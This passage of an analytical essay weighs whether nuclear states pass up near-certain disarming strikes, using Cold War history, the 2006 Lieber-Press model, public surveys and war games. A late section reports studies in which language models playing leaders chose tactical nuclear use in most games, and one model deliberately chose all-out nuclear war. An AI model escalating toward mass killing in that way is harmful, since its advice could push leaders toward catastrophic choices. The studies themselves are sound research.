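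These episodes still offer some support for the restraint view. Truman and Eisenhower rejected preventive war as a matter of policy, regardless of the latest estimate of Soviet strength. In 1961 the Soviet Union had at most a couple of dozen intercontinental missiles, which were slow to launch, and their number was due to multiply within two years. A government eager to be rid of its rival might have worked hard to improve a first strike's fair chance of success. Kennedy let the first-strike proposal lapse and wrote letters to Khrushchev. Some of his staff were appalled that the plan existed. Theodore Sorensen, his speechwriter, and Marcus Raskin, a White House aide, later described themselves as critics of it.

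On the opportunity view, the same papers show that leaders weighed the chances of a successful first strike and found them poor. Kennedy asked about surprise, warning time and how many missiles would survive. Preemption stayed in the plans throughout, so officials were keeping the option in case it became useful. When Kennedy finally decided that preemption was pointless, he cited the expected damage, and the words "no longer" suggest he thought it might once have had a point.

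The opportunity view better explains the documents from after 1949, because practical objections appear in them repeatedly, while moral objections appear mostly in remarks and recollections. But official papers are biased toward practical objections. A general's briefing would normally cover bomber losses but not the president's moral views, and a president who had privately decided never to strike first might still ask sensible questions about the plan.

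Calling 1961 a refusal to strike first is also a stretch. Kaysen's raid was meant for use after American troops had lost a battle in Germany, and no battle took place. Kennedy never had to choose between the raid, SIOP-62 and defeat, so his restraint was not tested under the conditions the plan assumed. Power, the officer most willing to strike first, thought the United States had photographed too little of the Soviet Union to know where its missiles were. Within a few years satellites had largely solved that problem for missiles at fixed sites, but by then the Soviet Union was putting more of its missiles in hardened silos and submarines.

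## Nuclear forces that looked vulnerable after 1963

American satellites found the Soviet Union's fixed missile sites, and the US Navy learned to find many of the submarines that carried its best-hidden weapons. From the 1980s to the 2000s, China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the United States, all at fixed sites. Russia let much of its Soviet arsenal decay after 1991. If any leader since 1963 has passed up a strike that was almost certain to disarm a rival, it was probably in one of these periods.

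### Trailing Soviet submarines

The political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green have argued that most experts overrate how safe Soviet submarines and mobile launchers were. Their *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) reconstructs how American intelligence tracked these forces.

Early Soviet missile submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to sail far into the Atlantic to threaten American cities. On the way they passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy listened for them with SOSUS, a network of microphones on the seabed. Sound can travel hundreds of miles underwater because it gets trapped in the layer where it moves slowest, bending back from the warmer water above and the higher-pressure water below. SOSUS gave only a rough position, but that was enough to direct an American attack submarine, which might then follow the Soviet boat for its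 whole patrol. The Americans followed so closely that they collided with their targets at least three times in 1970.

The Navy reportedly also tapped Soviet undersea cables, which carried details of patrols and repairs. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later recalled that the Navy could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew where they were. He was confident that it could do "something quite serious to the Soviet SSBN force" at very short notice. (SSBN is the Navy's term for a missile submarine.)

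Jeremiah's remark is good evidence that a senior officer thought the submarines were exposed. But sinking them would not have disarmed the Soviet Union, which by 1972 had about 1,500 long-range missiles in silos. Missile crews had once needed hours to launch, but could now do so in minutes during a crisis. The submarines were easiest to follow around 1970, when American missiles were too inaccurate to destroy silos reliably. When much more accurate missiles arrived in the later 1980s, newer Soviet submarines were already staying close to home and the first long-range mobile launchers had appeared.

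In July 1985 President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to threaten those launchers. According to an official history of the National Security Agency, the standard was to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force. That is damage limitation, since a quarter or more of the launchers could have survived a successful attack. Long and Green think that the agency located some rail-mobile missiles from their radio signals, but most of the evidence is still secret. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised their research but expected sceptics to object to its frequent reliance on words such as "likely" and "could have". Long and Green take no position on whether an American strike would have worked in any given year.

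They also don't show what presidents knew about the tracking or how they interpreted it. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, did not sound tempted to strike first in 1974 when he asked, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" The political scientist Tom Sauer quotes the remark in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy*, an exchange of letters (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007). Other officials may have seen things differently. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, found that American and Soviet leaders judged the nuclear balance inconsistently and subjectively, so an outsider's calculation is a poor guide to what a president believed. In October 1973, when the United States put its forces on higher alert to keep Soviet troops out of the Arab-Israeli war, no known record shows anyone proposing a disarming strike.

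### What the Soviet Union did when it felt exposed

Soviet leaders had good reason to know that their submarines were in danger. John Walker, a U.S. Navy communications specialist, began selling them American naval secrets in the late 1960s, including details of SOSUS. Washington's public statements also indicated the danger. A Center for Naval Analyses study, *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986), concluded that any reasonable analyst who read them would infer that Soviet missile submarines were targets.

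The Soviet Union built quieter submarines. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, note that the United States took years to recover even part of its ability to track them. The new Delta-class boats also carried missiles that could hit the United States from waters near home, where Soviet ships and aircraft could protect them. These waters were too shallow for sound to travel the long distances that SOSUS relied on.

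American planners responded by preparing to send attack submarines into the protected waters. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes the purpose as putting pressure on Moscow during a crisis or early in a world war. As in 1961, the United States tried to gain political advantage from its rival's vulnerability without attacking. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that American diplomats also used the arms control talks of the 1980s and early 1990s to shift the nuclear balance in their favor.

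The Soviet Union prepared to launch its land-based missiles on warning. Its officers would have preferred to strike first if war came, but they were deeply pessimistic about the chances of success. Former Soviet officials gave a similar account in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. They recalled that the high command believed America's missile fields were meant for a first strike, yet a 1968 Defence Ministry study found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first.

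Launch on warning was also dangerous because a false alarm could trigger a launch. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm.

Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985, was meant to ensure retaliation even if an American attack killed the Soviet leadership. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and contact with the high command was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. A leader who trusted Perimeter had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, because retaliation no longer depended on his being alive to order it.

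Perimeter was secret until after the Cold War, so it could not discourage an American attack. Green and Long illustrate this general problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet doomsday machine cannot deter an attack while it is secret. An American president in the late 1980s who thought that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation would have overestimated the chance of success.

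The Soviet response is better evidence of how exposed states behave than of how strong ones do. For two decades Soviet leaders knew that part of their force was vulnerable, and they hid, protected and readied their weapons without firing any. However, they always had enough missiles in silos to retaliate, so they never risked losing their whole force at once.

### China's few missiles

China's nuclear programme was a much easier target. In 1964, before China's first nuclear test, American officials considered bombing the sites where it was developing a weapon. China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. A State Department study had judged that a Chinese bomb would not be dangerous enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack.

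The Soviet Union came closer in 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border. China then had a small number of bombers and medium-range missiles. That August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. Chinese leaders were worried enough to leave Beijing in October. The Soviet Union did not attack, despite the crisis and its enormous advantage over China's weak force, which makes 1969 one of the better cases for the restraint view. But the diplomat's question may have been a bluff to get China to negotiate, which it did, and a strike could have led to a land war with the most populous country in the world. It is also unclear how likely Soviet leaders thought a strike was to succeed.

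In the 1980s China began to deploy missiles that could reach the whole United States. Lieber and Press (2006) described the force two decades later in *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*. According to unclassified American estimates, China still had only 18 of these missiles, each at a fixed site with a single warhead. Crews kept the warheads in storage, and they left the missiles empty because the liquid fuel corroded them within a day. Fuelling took about two hours. China had no advanced warning system and no working missile submarine. Lieber and Press concluded that an American first strike could succeed even if China had put its forces on alert.

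If each American warhead had a 90 percent chance of destroying its target and failures were independent, firing three at each of China's 18 long-range missiles would have given about a 98 percent chance of destroying them all. Any surviving missile would have needed hours of preparation before launch, during which the United States could have attacked it again. China was rumoured to have decoy silos, but Lieber and Press calculated that it would have needed nearly a thousand to make a strike on China as hard as one on Russia.

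This is the strongest counterexample to the claim that no state has ever had a near-certain chance, but it has one large gap because the missiles aimed at America were a minority of China's weapons. Sauer estimated that China had 80 to 130 weapons, about 30 of them with intercontinental range. A strike that destroyed every long-range missile could still have left dozens of weapons able to hit Japan or American bases in Asia.

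There is also no sign that a president considered a strike. In March 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups. China kept its missiles unfuelled, which made them easy to destroy but also gave Clinton little reason to fear a surprise nuclear attack, so q, the fear of attack, was close to zero. The United States was also much stronger in conventional weapons and could defend Taiwan without a nuclear war. Clinton's restraint therefore fits the opportunity view as well as the restraint view.

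### The 2006 model of a strike on Russia

Lieber and Press's claim about Russia drew a stronger reaction. They calculated that the United States was nearly able to destroy Russia's entire long-range arsenal. By their count, Russia had 58 percent fewer land-based long-range missiles and 80 percent fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union had in its last days. The submarine fleet made about two patrols a year, down from 60 in 1990, so an attacker could have waited until all of the submarines were in port. Mobile launchers rarely left their bases. Russia's radar network also had a gap facing the Pacific, through which American submarines could fire undetected.

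Lieber and Press's computer model matched American warheads to Russian targets, assigning the most accurate weapons to the hardest targets and the fastest to the forces that could react most quickly. To minimize Moscow's warning, it assigned at least one submarine warhead or stealthy cruise missile to each Russian weapon system. In the model, the attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and long-range land missile. That was still true if American weapons were 20 percent less accurate than expected, or only 70 percent reliable, or if Russian silos were 50 percent harder. They cautioned that a real attack would involve many uncertainties and said they did not think one was likely.

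Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, disputed this account of their decay. In *Open to question*, Podvig (2006) called some of the assumptions about Russia's forces questionable. An earlier reply on his website, *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), objected that the article had left out successful Russian missile tests. In *Beyond MAD*, Safranchuk (2006) reported that Russian commentators dismissed the argument but speculated eagerly about why anyone had published it.

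In his exchange of letters with Lieber and Press, the political scientist James Wirtz made the more damaging criticism that the model assumed its own result. It assumed that Russia was at its least prepared and that the United States could ready its whole force without Russian satellites or spies noticing. It also assumed that Russia could not launch before the first warheads landed. With those advantages, Wirtz wrote, the outcome was the same as if Russia had no nuclear weapons.

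Lieber and Press answered that they had tested their results against less reliable and less accurate weapons. Those tests account for individual misses, but not for a shared error such as an undetected submarine at sea or a warning that got through. The large number of targets also made complete success less likely. The modeled attack used 2,890 warheads against 799 targets. If every target had to be destroyed and the attacker had a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of complete success would be only 45 percent. Some targets probably mattered less than others, so the real figure could have been higher, but a president would have had to rely on an untested model.

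The strike would also have killed or injured millions of people. An older study had estimated 25 to 54 million casualties from a larger attack on Soviet nuclear forces, and Wirtz expected a number near the low end of that range. A president could have refused for that reason alone, but there is no evidence that President Bush was ever asked. His administration was helping Russia to guard its nuclear weapons and had proposed working together on missile defence.

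### Opportunity without a motive

Wirtz objects more broadly that motive and opportunity tend not to coincide, because a crisis that gave a leader a reason to strike would also lead both sides to alert their forces. Moving a few launchers or sending a submarine to sea could spoil the attack. If he is right, the peaceful years after the Cold War are weak evidence of how a frightened president would behave if a strike were almost certain to succeed. *The Fragile Balance of Terror* describes a similar argument about the whole period since 1945 (Narang and Sagan 2022). On this argument, nobody has used nuclear weapons because no crisis or war has had high enough stakes for a nuclear power to seriously consider it.

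Supporters of the restraint view can reply that a leader who wanted to be rid of a rival would attack during a calm period, when the rival was unprepared, rather than wait for a crisis. The United States had such opportunities against China for about 25 years and against Russia for perhaps a decade, and took none of them. This is some evidence against the idea that powerful states attack whenever they expect to get away with it.

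The absence of an American strike in this period is weak evidence of constant restraint, because the United States had little to gain from one. Russia was no longer an enemy, and China could not yet challenge American power in Asia. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader with a near-certain chance of success but no pressing quarrel would strike in 2 percent of years under conditional restraint and in 0.1 percent under constant restraint. The probability of twenty-five years without a strike would then be about 60 percent under conditional restraint and 98 percent under constant restraint. That record would favour constant restraint by only 1.6 to 1, even if American leaders knew throughout that a strike would probably work.

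The two sides also disagree about how much risk leaders will accept. Wirtz thinks that even a remote possibility of retaliation would stop all but the most reckless. Lieber and Press reply that governments gambled far more than a single city in the world wars. They add that in the 1950s the United States planned to launch a massive nuclear attack if a Soviet invasion of Europe was imminent, although its leaders were never sure of escaping retaliation. These are fair examples of risk-taking, but those governments were at war or expected to be, which was not America's position towards China or Russia in 2006.

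Sauer gives more credit to the nuclear taboo, the moral norm against using such weapons, and thinks it has grown stronger with time. Lieber and Press reply that nobody has measured whether the taboo cuts the chance of nuclear use by 20 percent or by 80 percent, and that frightened countries break taboos, as the United States did with torture after the September 2001 attacks. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of their later work and three other books, explains their argument that a small and vulnerable arsenal protects its owner in peacetime but becomes a prime target once fighting starts. No nuclear power has yet fought a major war against a rival with such an arsenal.

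### North Korea in 2017

In 2017 the United States had a motive to strike North Korea's small nuclear force. North Korea tested its first long-range missiles that July and what it called a hydrogen bomb in September. President Trump threatened it with "fire and fury", and his national security adviser, H. R. McMaster, said publicly that the administration was preparing options that included preventive war. Officials reportedly discussed a limited attack, nicknamed the "bloody nose", to frighten North Korea into giving up its weapons.

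A limited attack would not have been a disarming strike, and the Pentagon did not think it could carry one out from the air. When two members of Congress asked about the risks of war, Rear Admiral Michael Dumont of the Joint Staff replied that only a ground invasion could locate and destroy every part of North Korea's nuclear programme with complete certainty. North Korea kept its missiles on mobile launchers and in tunnels. Even without nuclear weapons, it could have shelled Seoul with artillery.

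Trump did not attack, and in June 2018 he met the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, in Singapore. Unlike with China in the 1990s, there was a crisis and open talk of striking first, but military leaders did not offer the president good odds. If Dumont had been able to say that the United States knew where every warhead was, Trump's decision would have been a real test of the restraint view.

### Attacks on Russian and Pakistani bases in 2025

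Two attacks in 2025 tested a different kind of restraint, that of a nuclear power under attack. On 1 June Ukraine launched more than 100 small drones from trucks deep inside Russia. The drones struck several air bases and hit nuclear-capable bombers. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials thought about 20 were hit and half of those destroyed. Russia's published policy allows it to consider using nuclear weapons if an attack threatens its ability to retaliate, but it responded with conventional missiles and drones.

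Ukraine attacked the bombers because Russia was using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and was not trying to disarm Russia. The attack did not hit Russia's silos, mobile launchers or submarines, which carry most of its long-range warheads. Russia's leaders could be furious about the loss without fearing that they would lose the rest of their arsenal unless they used it.

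A few weeks earlier India had bombed Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India had already become the first nuclear power to bomb another's undisputed territory, in 2019, as Narang and Sagan point out. This time it went much further, first striking sites it linked to militant groups on 7 May and then, by 10 May, firing missiles at Pakistani air bases. One of the bases, Nur Khan, is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan fired back with conventional weapons, and the fighting stopped on 10 May.

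Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, argues that countries are still afraid of cornering nuclear-armed enemies or attacking their homelands. Ukraine and India each attacked a nuclear-armed enemy's homeland but stopped well short of cornering it. India used conventional missiles against runways, radars and hangars, and it denied hitting a site where Pakistan was rumoured to store nuclear weapons. Pakistan had about 170 warheads and no reason to think India had found them. Pakistan's generals might have seen a few strikes near the command headquarters very differently if they had believed India was tracking their mobile launchers.

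## Survey experiments and war games on striking first

There is no clear historical case of a leader who believed that a strike would almost certainly disarm a nuclear power, so researchers study invented crises. In a survey experiment, they randomly assign people to groups and give each group the same story with one detail changed. If the groups answer differently, the changed detail is very probably the reason. In a war game, players act as leaders making decisions in an unfolding crisis. Both methods let researchers vary the strike's odds of success while keeping the rest of the crisis the same.

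### Support for nuclear strikes that work better

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested whether Americans would be more willing to use nuclear weapons if they worked better than conventional ones. American adults read a mock news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria. The United States could attack the laboratory with nuclear or conventional missiles, and both attacks would kill about the same number of civilians. The nuclear attack always had a 90 percent chance of success, while the conventional attack had a 90, 70 or 45 percent chance, depending on the group.

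About one in five people preferred a nuclear attack to a conventional one when both were equally likely to succeed. The share rose to about two in five when the conventional attack's chance of success fell to 70 percent, and to about half when it fell to 45 percent. Press and colleagues concluded that Americans have only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judge them mainly by their military usefulness. Opponents of the nuclear attack mostly feared setting a precedent that other countries might follow against the United States or its allies.

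This supports the opportunity view only indirectly, because the nuclear attack's chance of success stayed the same while the conventional attack's fell. Al-Qaeda also had no nuclear weapons to fire back, so the United States would not have lost any cities if the attack had failed. About half of the participants still rejected the nuclear attack when it was twice as likely to succeed as the conventional one. So C, the downside of striking even when the strike works, seems to be large for many people.

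### Enemy civilians and American soldiers

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) asked Americans to imagine a ground war in Iran that would kill about 20,000 more American troops, and a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that could end it. A majority put the troops and the war's aims ahead of Iranian civilians, even when the strike would kill millions.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes a larger version of this experiment, with 2,957 American adults from an online panel. Some groups were told how many American soldiers would die if the ground war continued, with numbers from 100 to 40,000, while others saw no figure. In most versions, a nuclear strike would prevent all these deaths but kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians.

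Support for the smaller strike rose from 13.8 percent when the story gave no figure for American deaths to 50 percent when the figure was 40,000. Support for the larger strike rose from 14.8 to 35.9 percent. More than a fifth of participants chose a nuclear strike to save 100 soldiers. These results suggest that people respond to the expected loss from waiting, as the fearful leader's rule assumes. The exact percentages are less reliable, because Sagan and Valentino found majority support with 20,000 soldiers at risk, while support in the later study reached half only at 40,000.

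In two versions of the scenario, the strike saved 8,000 American soldiers. It cut expected deaths from 8,000 to zero in the first and from 20,000 to 12,000 in the second, and support was lower in the second. If leaders also value removing a danger more than reducing it, a disarming strike could tempt them much more than a strike that only limited damage, even if both saved the same number of lives. Better tracking would then matter most when it made complete success seem likely.

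Support for nuclear use also depended on which options participants saw. Researchers first asked some participants to choose between the ground war and the nuclear strike that would kill 2 million people, then added the strike that would kill 100,000. Support for a nuclear strike of either size rose from 27.6 to 40 percent. One participant said the smaller strike was "kind of like a bargain". Kaysen's proposed raid of 1961 owed some of its appeal to a similar comparison with the much deadlier SIOP-62. When participants had seen the smaller strike first, adding the larger one barely changed total support, which went from 31.6 to 32.2 percent.

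Average results may be a poor guide to how any particular president would act. The researchers scored participants on eight attitudes that they linked to punishment, such as support for the death penalty. The most punitive group was almost five times as likely as the least punitive to choose a nuclear strike. A nuclear decision may rest with one person, so a country's restraint could depend heavily on who is in office.

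Critics doubt that answers to such scenarios reveal much about real decisions. The blog post *Americans Are Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians?* (2019) objected that the Iran scenario asked people to approve a flagrant violation of the Geneva Conventions. A real president would hear from lawyers and from officers who might refuse the order. Koch and Wells (2019), in *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don’t Understand the Consequences?*, asked whether supporters know what the blast, radiation and fires would do to people.

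The Iran experiments also don't test how people respond to a small chance of nuclear retaliation, which is what matters most for a disarming strike. In the scenario, Iran had no nuclear weapons, the target was a city, and the strike always did what the military promised. The experiments measure how people trade one group's lives against another's.

### A strike on nuclear-armed North Korea

One survey did include the chance of retaliation. *What do Americans really think about conflict with nuclear North Korea?* (2019), by Haworth, Sagan and Valentino, used a fictional news article in which North Korea resumed testing long-range missiles. UPI (2019) reported that participants read how likely each possible US response was to provoke retaliation, then chose one. Some groups considered a conventional strike and others a nuclear one, and the expected civilian casualties ranged from 15,000 to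 1.5 million.

Most people in every version preferred not to strike, but about a third were willing to use nuclear weapons. UPI called such an attack preemptive, but it would have been preventive because no enemy attack was imminent.

One supporter of a strike, quoted in 38 North's *A US Preventive Strike Against North Korea* (2019), wrote "with strike 10 percent chance of retaliation, without strike, 100 percent chance". In the fearful leader's rule, this sets s at 0.90 and q at 1. If the two attacks would do equal damage, striking is better unless C is more than 90 percent of that damage. The reasoning is valid, but North Korea's missile tests did not make an attack on America certain. 38 North criticised the article for leaving out diplomacy, American deterrence and North Korea's own reasons not to attack, so some participants may have assumed that war was coming anyway. When researchers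 do not state q, people supply their own figure, and their answers about whether to strike partly reflect how much they fear an attack.

The survey gives some support to both sides. A majority held back even when the chance of retaliation was only 10 percent. But if leaders were as willing to strike as this public, with a one-in-three chance of striking in each crisis, the probability of at least one strike across ten such crises would be about 98 percent. North Korea is also a small nuclear power, whereas retaliation from Russia or China could destroy the United States. People who would accept a 10 percent risk of losing one or two cities might refuse a 1 percent risk of national destruction.

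Smetana and Onderco (2023), in *From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud?*, presented a representative sample of Russians with hypothetical scenarios of a war with NATO. National surveys in India and Pakistan have found substantial willingness to use nuclear weapons first in a war between the two countries. These surveys cover nuclear use once fighting has begun, not an attempt to destroy the enemy's whole arsenal.

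### Whether officials think like the public

*Atomic Responsiveness* reports an experiment on British members of parliament and on British and American government employees, which varied how strongly the public supported a nuclear strike. When public support was high, the participants were more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. Public support also affected whether they thought national leaders would order a strike, according to Peace Research Center Prague's announcement of the study, *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025).

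This makes the public surveys more relevant, because it suggests that political damage is a part of C that can shrink. If heavy losses make voters more willing to accept a nuclear strike, leaders may become more willing too. However, the effect on officials' willingness to strike first was for attacks on countries without nuclear weapons. A politician who follows public opinion when the enemy cannot retaliate might ignore it when the capital is at risk.

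Officials and the public can also see the same risk differently. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) gave British members of parliament and members of the British public a story in which Russia invaded Estonia and threatened NATO. The public thought an accidental nuclear launch was more likely when a computer system controlled the threatened launch than when humans controlled it, but the members of parliament did not. Researchers therefore can't assume that a result from an online panel would hold for cabinet members.

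### War games with human players

War games are closer to real decisions than surveys are, because players have to argue with colleagues and deal with the results of earlier moves. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article on why states have not used nuclear weapons, draws on both and calls such evidence impressive but contested.

In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly studied the records of 26 political-military games that American officials and experts played between 1958 and 1972. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, whether or not their opponents had any. Their restraint against opponents without nuclear weapons is the more useful finding because fear of nuclear retaliation by those opponents cannot explain it, although some players may have worried about the Soviet Union.

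The players in Pauly's games were the sort of people who would have advised a president, and they look much more cautious than the public in the surveys. The games support the restraint view better than any survey does. But they were not experiments, because the designers did not randomly give some teams better odds than others. The players also were not deciding whether to launch a disarming strike that was almost certain to work. And they knew that colleagues were watching, so they might have held back to avoid looking reckless.

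*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by the political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, came closer to the problem of exposed forces. It describes a war game in which 580 players worked in teams to lead a country through a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Some teams learned that their own nuclear command system might be open to cyberattack, some had a cyber weapon that could get into the rival's system, and others had both conditions or neither.

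Teams that feared for their command system did not rush to use nuclear weapons before they lost them, but some gave lower-ranking officers launch authority in advance or turned to automation. Teams with a cyber weapon tended to plan more aggressive counterforce campaigns. The researchers concluded that overconfidence in such a weapon was a greater danger than fear of being hacked.

The result favours the opportunity view on how the stronger side behaves. Players who thought they could disable the rival's nuclear forces became more willing to attack them. The result also fits the Soviet Union's defensive response when its submarines were exposed. Still, a counterforce campaign can use conventional or cyber weapons, so planning one is a smaller step than ordering a nuclear disarming strike. An attacker who gets into a command system also may not know where every weapon is. A crew that has lost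 contact with its leaders may still have a working missile and orders for what to do.

States might automate nuclear launches for reasons besides vulnerability. Schwartz and Horowitz found some inconsistent evidence that nuclear threats seem more credible or work better when a computer would carry them out. A state whose second-strike forces are exposed could then see automation as a way to frighten its rival as well as to guarantee retaliation.

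### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can also have language models play the leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in February 2026. They led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both models simultaneously chose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a choice with a more extreme one.

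Payne ran 21 games with 329 turns in total. By his count, models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each of three levels of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
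| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident made its choice more extreme. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one game. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession.

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in only 17 percent of its games without a deadline, but in every game with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Real crises also seldom end on a fixed turn with a declared winner.

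In one scenario, which resembles the problem of preemption, each model reads that its opponent may launch a massive nuclear attack within hours and that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn of a game against GPT-5.2. Claude, playing against Gemini in the same scenario, chose to de-escalate. It reasoned that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive moves for preparations to attack, which is close to Schelling's account of reciprocal fear.

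Even this story offered no option to destroy the enemy's whole nuclear force. The most extreme option was an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The background description rated one country's first-strike ability as moderate and the other's as limited, which seems inconsistent with the promise that whoever fired first would probably survive. The side that had escalated further also generally gained territory, so the high rates of nuclear use in these games are partly a result of the games' design.

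In August 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, found much less nuclear use. The researchers gave eight models 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. They asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could take no forceful action, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. Nuclear use made up less than 2 percent of each model's answers, and Claude never chose it. Nuclear threats made up 8 to 22 percent.

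GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the gap between them comes largely from their design. Part of the gap arises because Payne's games gave models many chances to use nuclear weapons. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, and two models made a choice in each turn. If each of about 31 choices had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, just under half of the games would include at least one nuclear attack. The rest of the gap probably reflects repeated provocation, deadlines and rules that rewarded escalation, none of which appear in a single multiple-choice question.

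The models' answers were also unstable. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Models chose nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea but only 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy.

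Neither study compared the models with people facing the same nuclear decisions. The nearest comparison comes from a war game between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national security experts.

These results are poor evidence about human leaders. A language model's answers come from its training text and the further training its developer added. It has no cities to lose and will not face an election or a trial. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also considers the familiar argument that no crisis has yet tested human restraint hard enough.

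The studies are more useful as evidence about the advice models might give leaders. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but models could still help write the assessments and lists of options that leaders read. The Iran experiment showed that adding a smaller nuclear strike to such a list can make people more willing to use a nuclear weapon. A model that readily suggests nuclear threats could have a similar effect. A leader who asks a model only once may also never learn that it would have given different advice if asked again.

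### An experiment with a near-certain strike

None of these studies offered participants an almost certain chance to disarm a nuclear power as strong as Russia or China. A better experiment would recruit former ministers, senior military officers and the officials who brief them, preferably from several countries. Each would read about a crisis with a rival that has silos, mobile launchers and missile submarines. The researchers would randomly set the chance that a first strike prevents any retaliation at 50, 90 or 99 percent, and the chance that the rival will attack first at zero or 20 percent.

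A 20 percent chance of attack would be a useful value to test. By the thresholds worked out earlier, a leader whose C is a twentieth of D would wait at 50 percent odds of success but strike at 90 or 99 percent, while a leader whose C is a fifth of D would wait in all three cases. A strike rate that rose with the odds of success would be evidence of conditional restraint. Distinguishing a 1 percent strike rate from a 10 percent rate would take roughly 100 people in each of the six groups, or 600 in total. Schneider and her colleagues recruited about that many, but their players decided in teams and so made far fewer separate decisions.

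The researchers could also estimate C directly. They would tell participants to assume that a strike is certain to prevent retaliation, then ask how likely an enemy attack would have to be before they would order one. If the enemy's first strike and its retaliation would do equal damage, the probability a participant gives is C as a share of D. Someone with a threshold of 20 percent has a C of 0.20D, and someone who would refuse even if an attack were certain has a C larger than D. It would be useful to know how many experienced officials would always refuse, because better tracking could not lead them to strike.

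To avoid the faults of earlier studies, the briefing would need to offer participants other choices, such as talks, concessions and dispersing their own forces, and only some groups should face a deadline. Researchers should then ask participants what odds they believed, because an officer who is told 99 percent but believes 70 has not faced a near-certain strike. Telling some groups that the estimate came from an AI system and others that it came from human analysts would show whether the source affects that belief.

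Some participants might strike more readily because the stakes would still be imaginary, while others might refuse because they wanted to look responsible. Comparing anonymous answers with decisions made in front of colleagues would help measure the effect of wanting to look responsible. The effect of imaginary stakes is harder to deal with, and it would make a high rate of refusal more convincing than a high rate of attack.

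## How well submarines and mobile missiles can be tracked

Public evidence as of late 2026 suggests that AI has made mobile launchers easier to find but has done little to expose submarines on patrol. AI helps mainly by sorting satellite images and intercepted signals far faster than human analysts can. A disarming strike would require an attacker to locate all of a rival's hidden weapons at the same time, and no country has publicly shown that it can. Militaries keep their best tracking results secret, so attackers may be closer to this ability than open sources suggest.

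The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reported that the United States, China and Russia were sharply increasing their spending on finding mobile missiles. It predicted that this would contribute to arms races, since a state can offset better reconnaissance by building more weapons.

### Finding a launcher from space

Optical satellites photograph the ground, but they need daylight and clear skies. Radar satellites send out radio pulses and build images from the echoes, so they also work at night and through cloud. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* describes radar satellites watching broad areas and optical ones returning quickly to identify what is there. AI can compare each radar image with earlier ones and direct a camera to anything that has moved.

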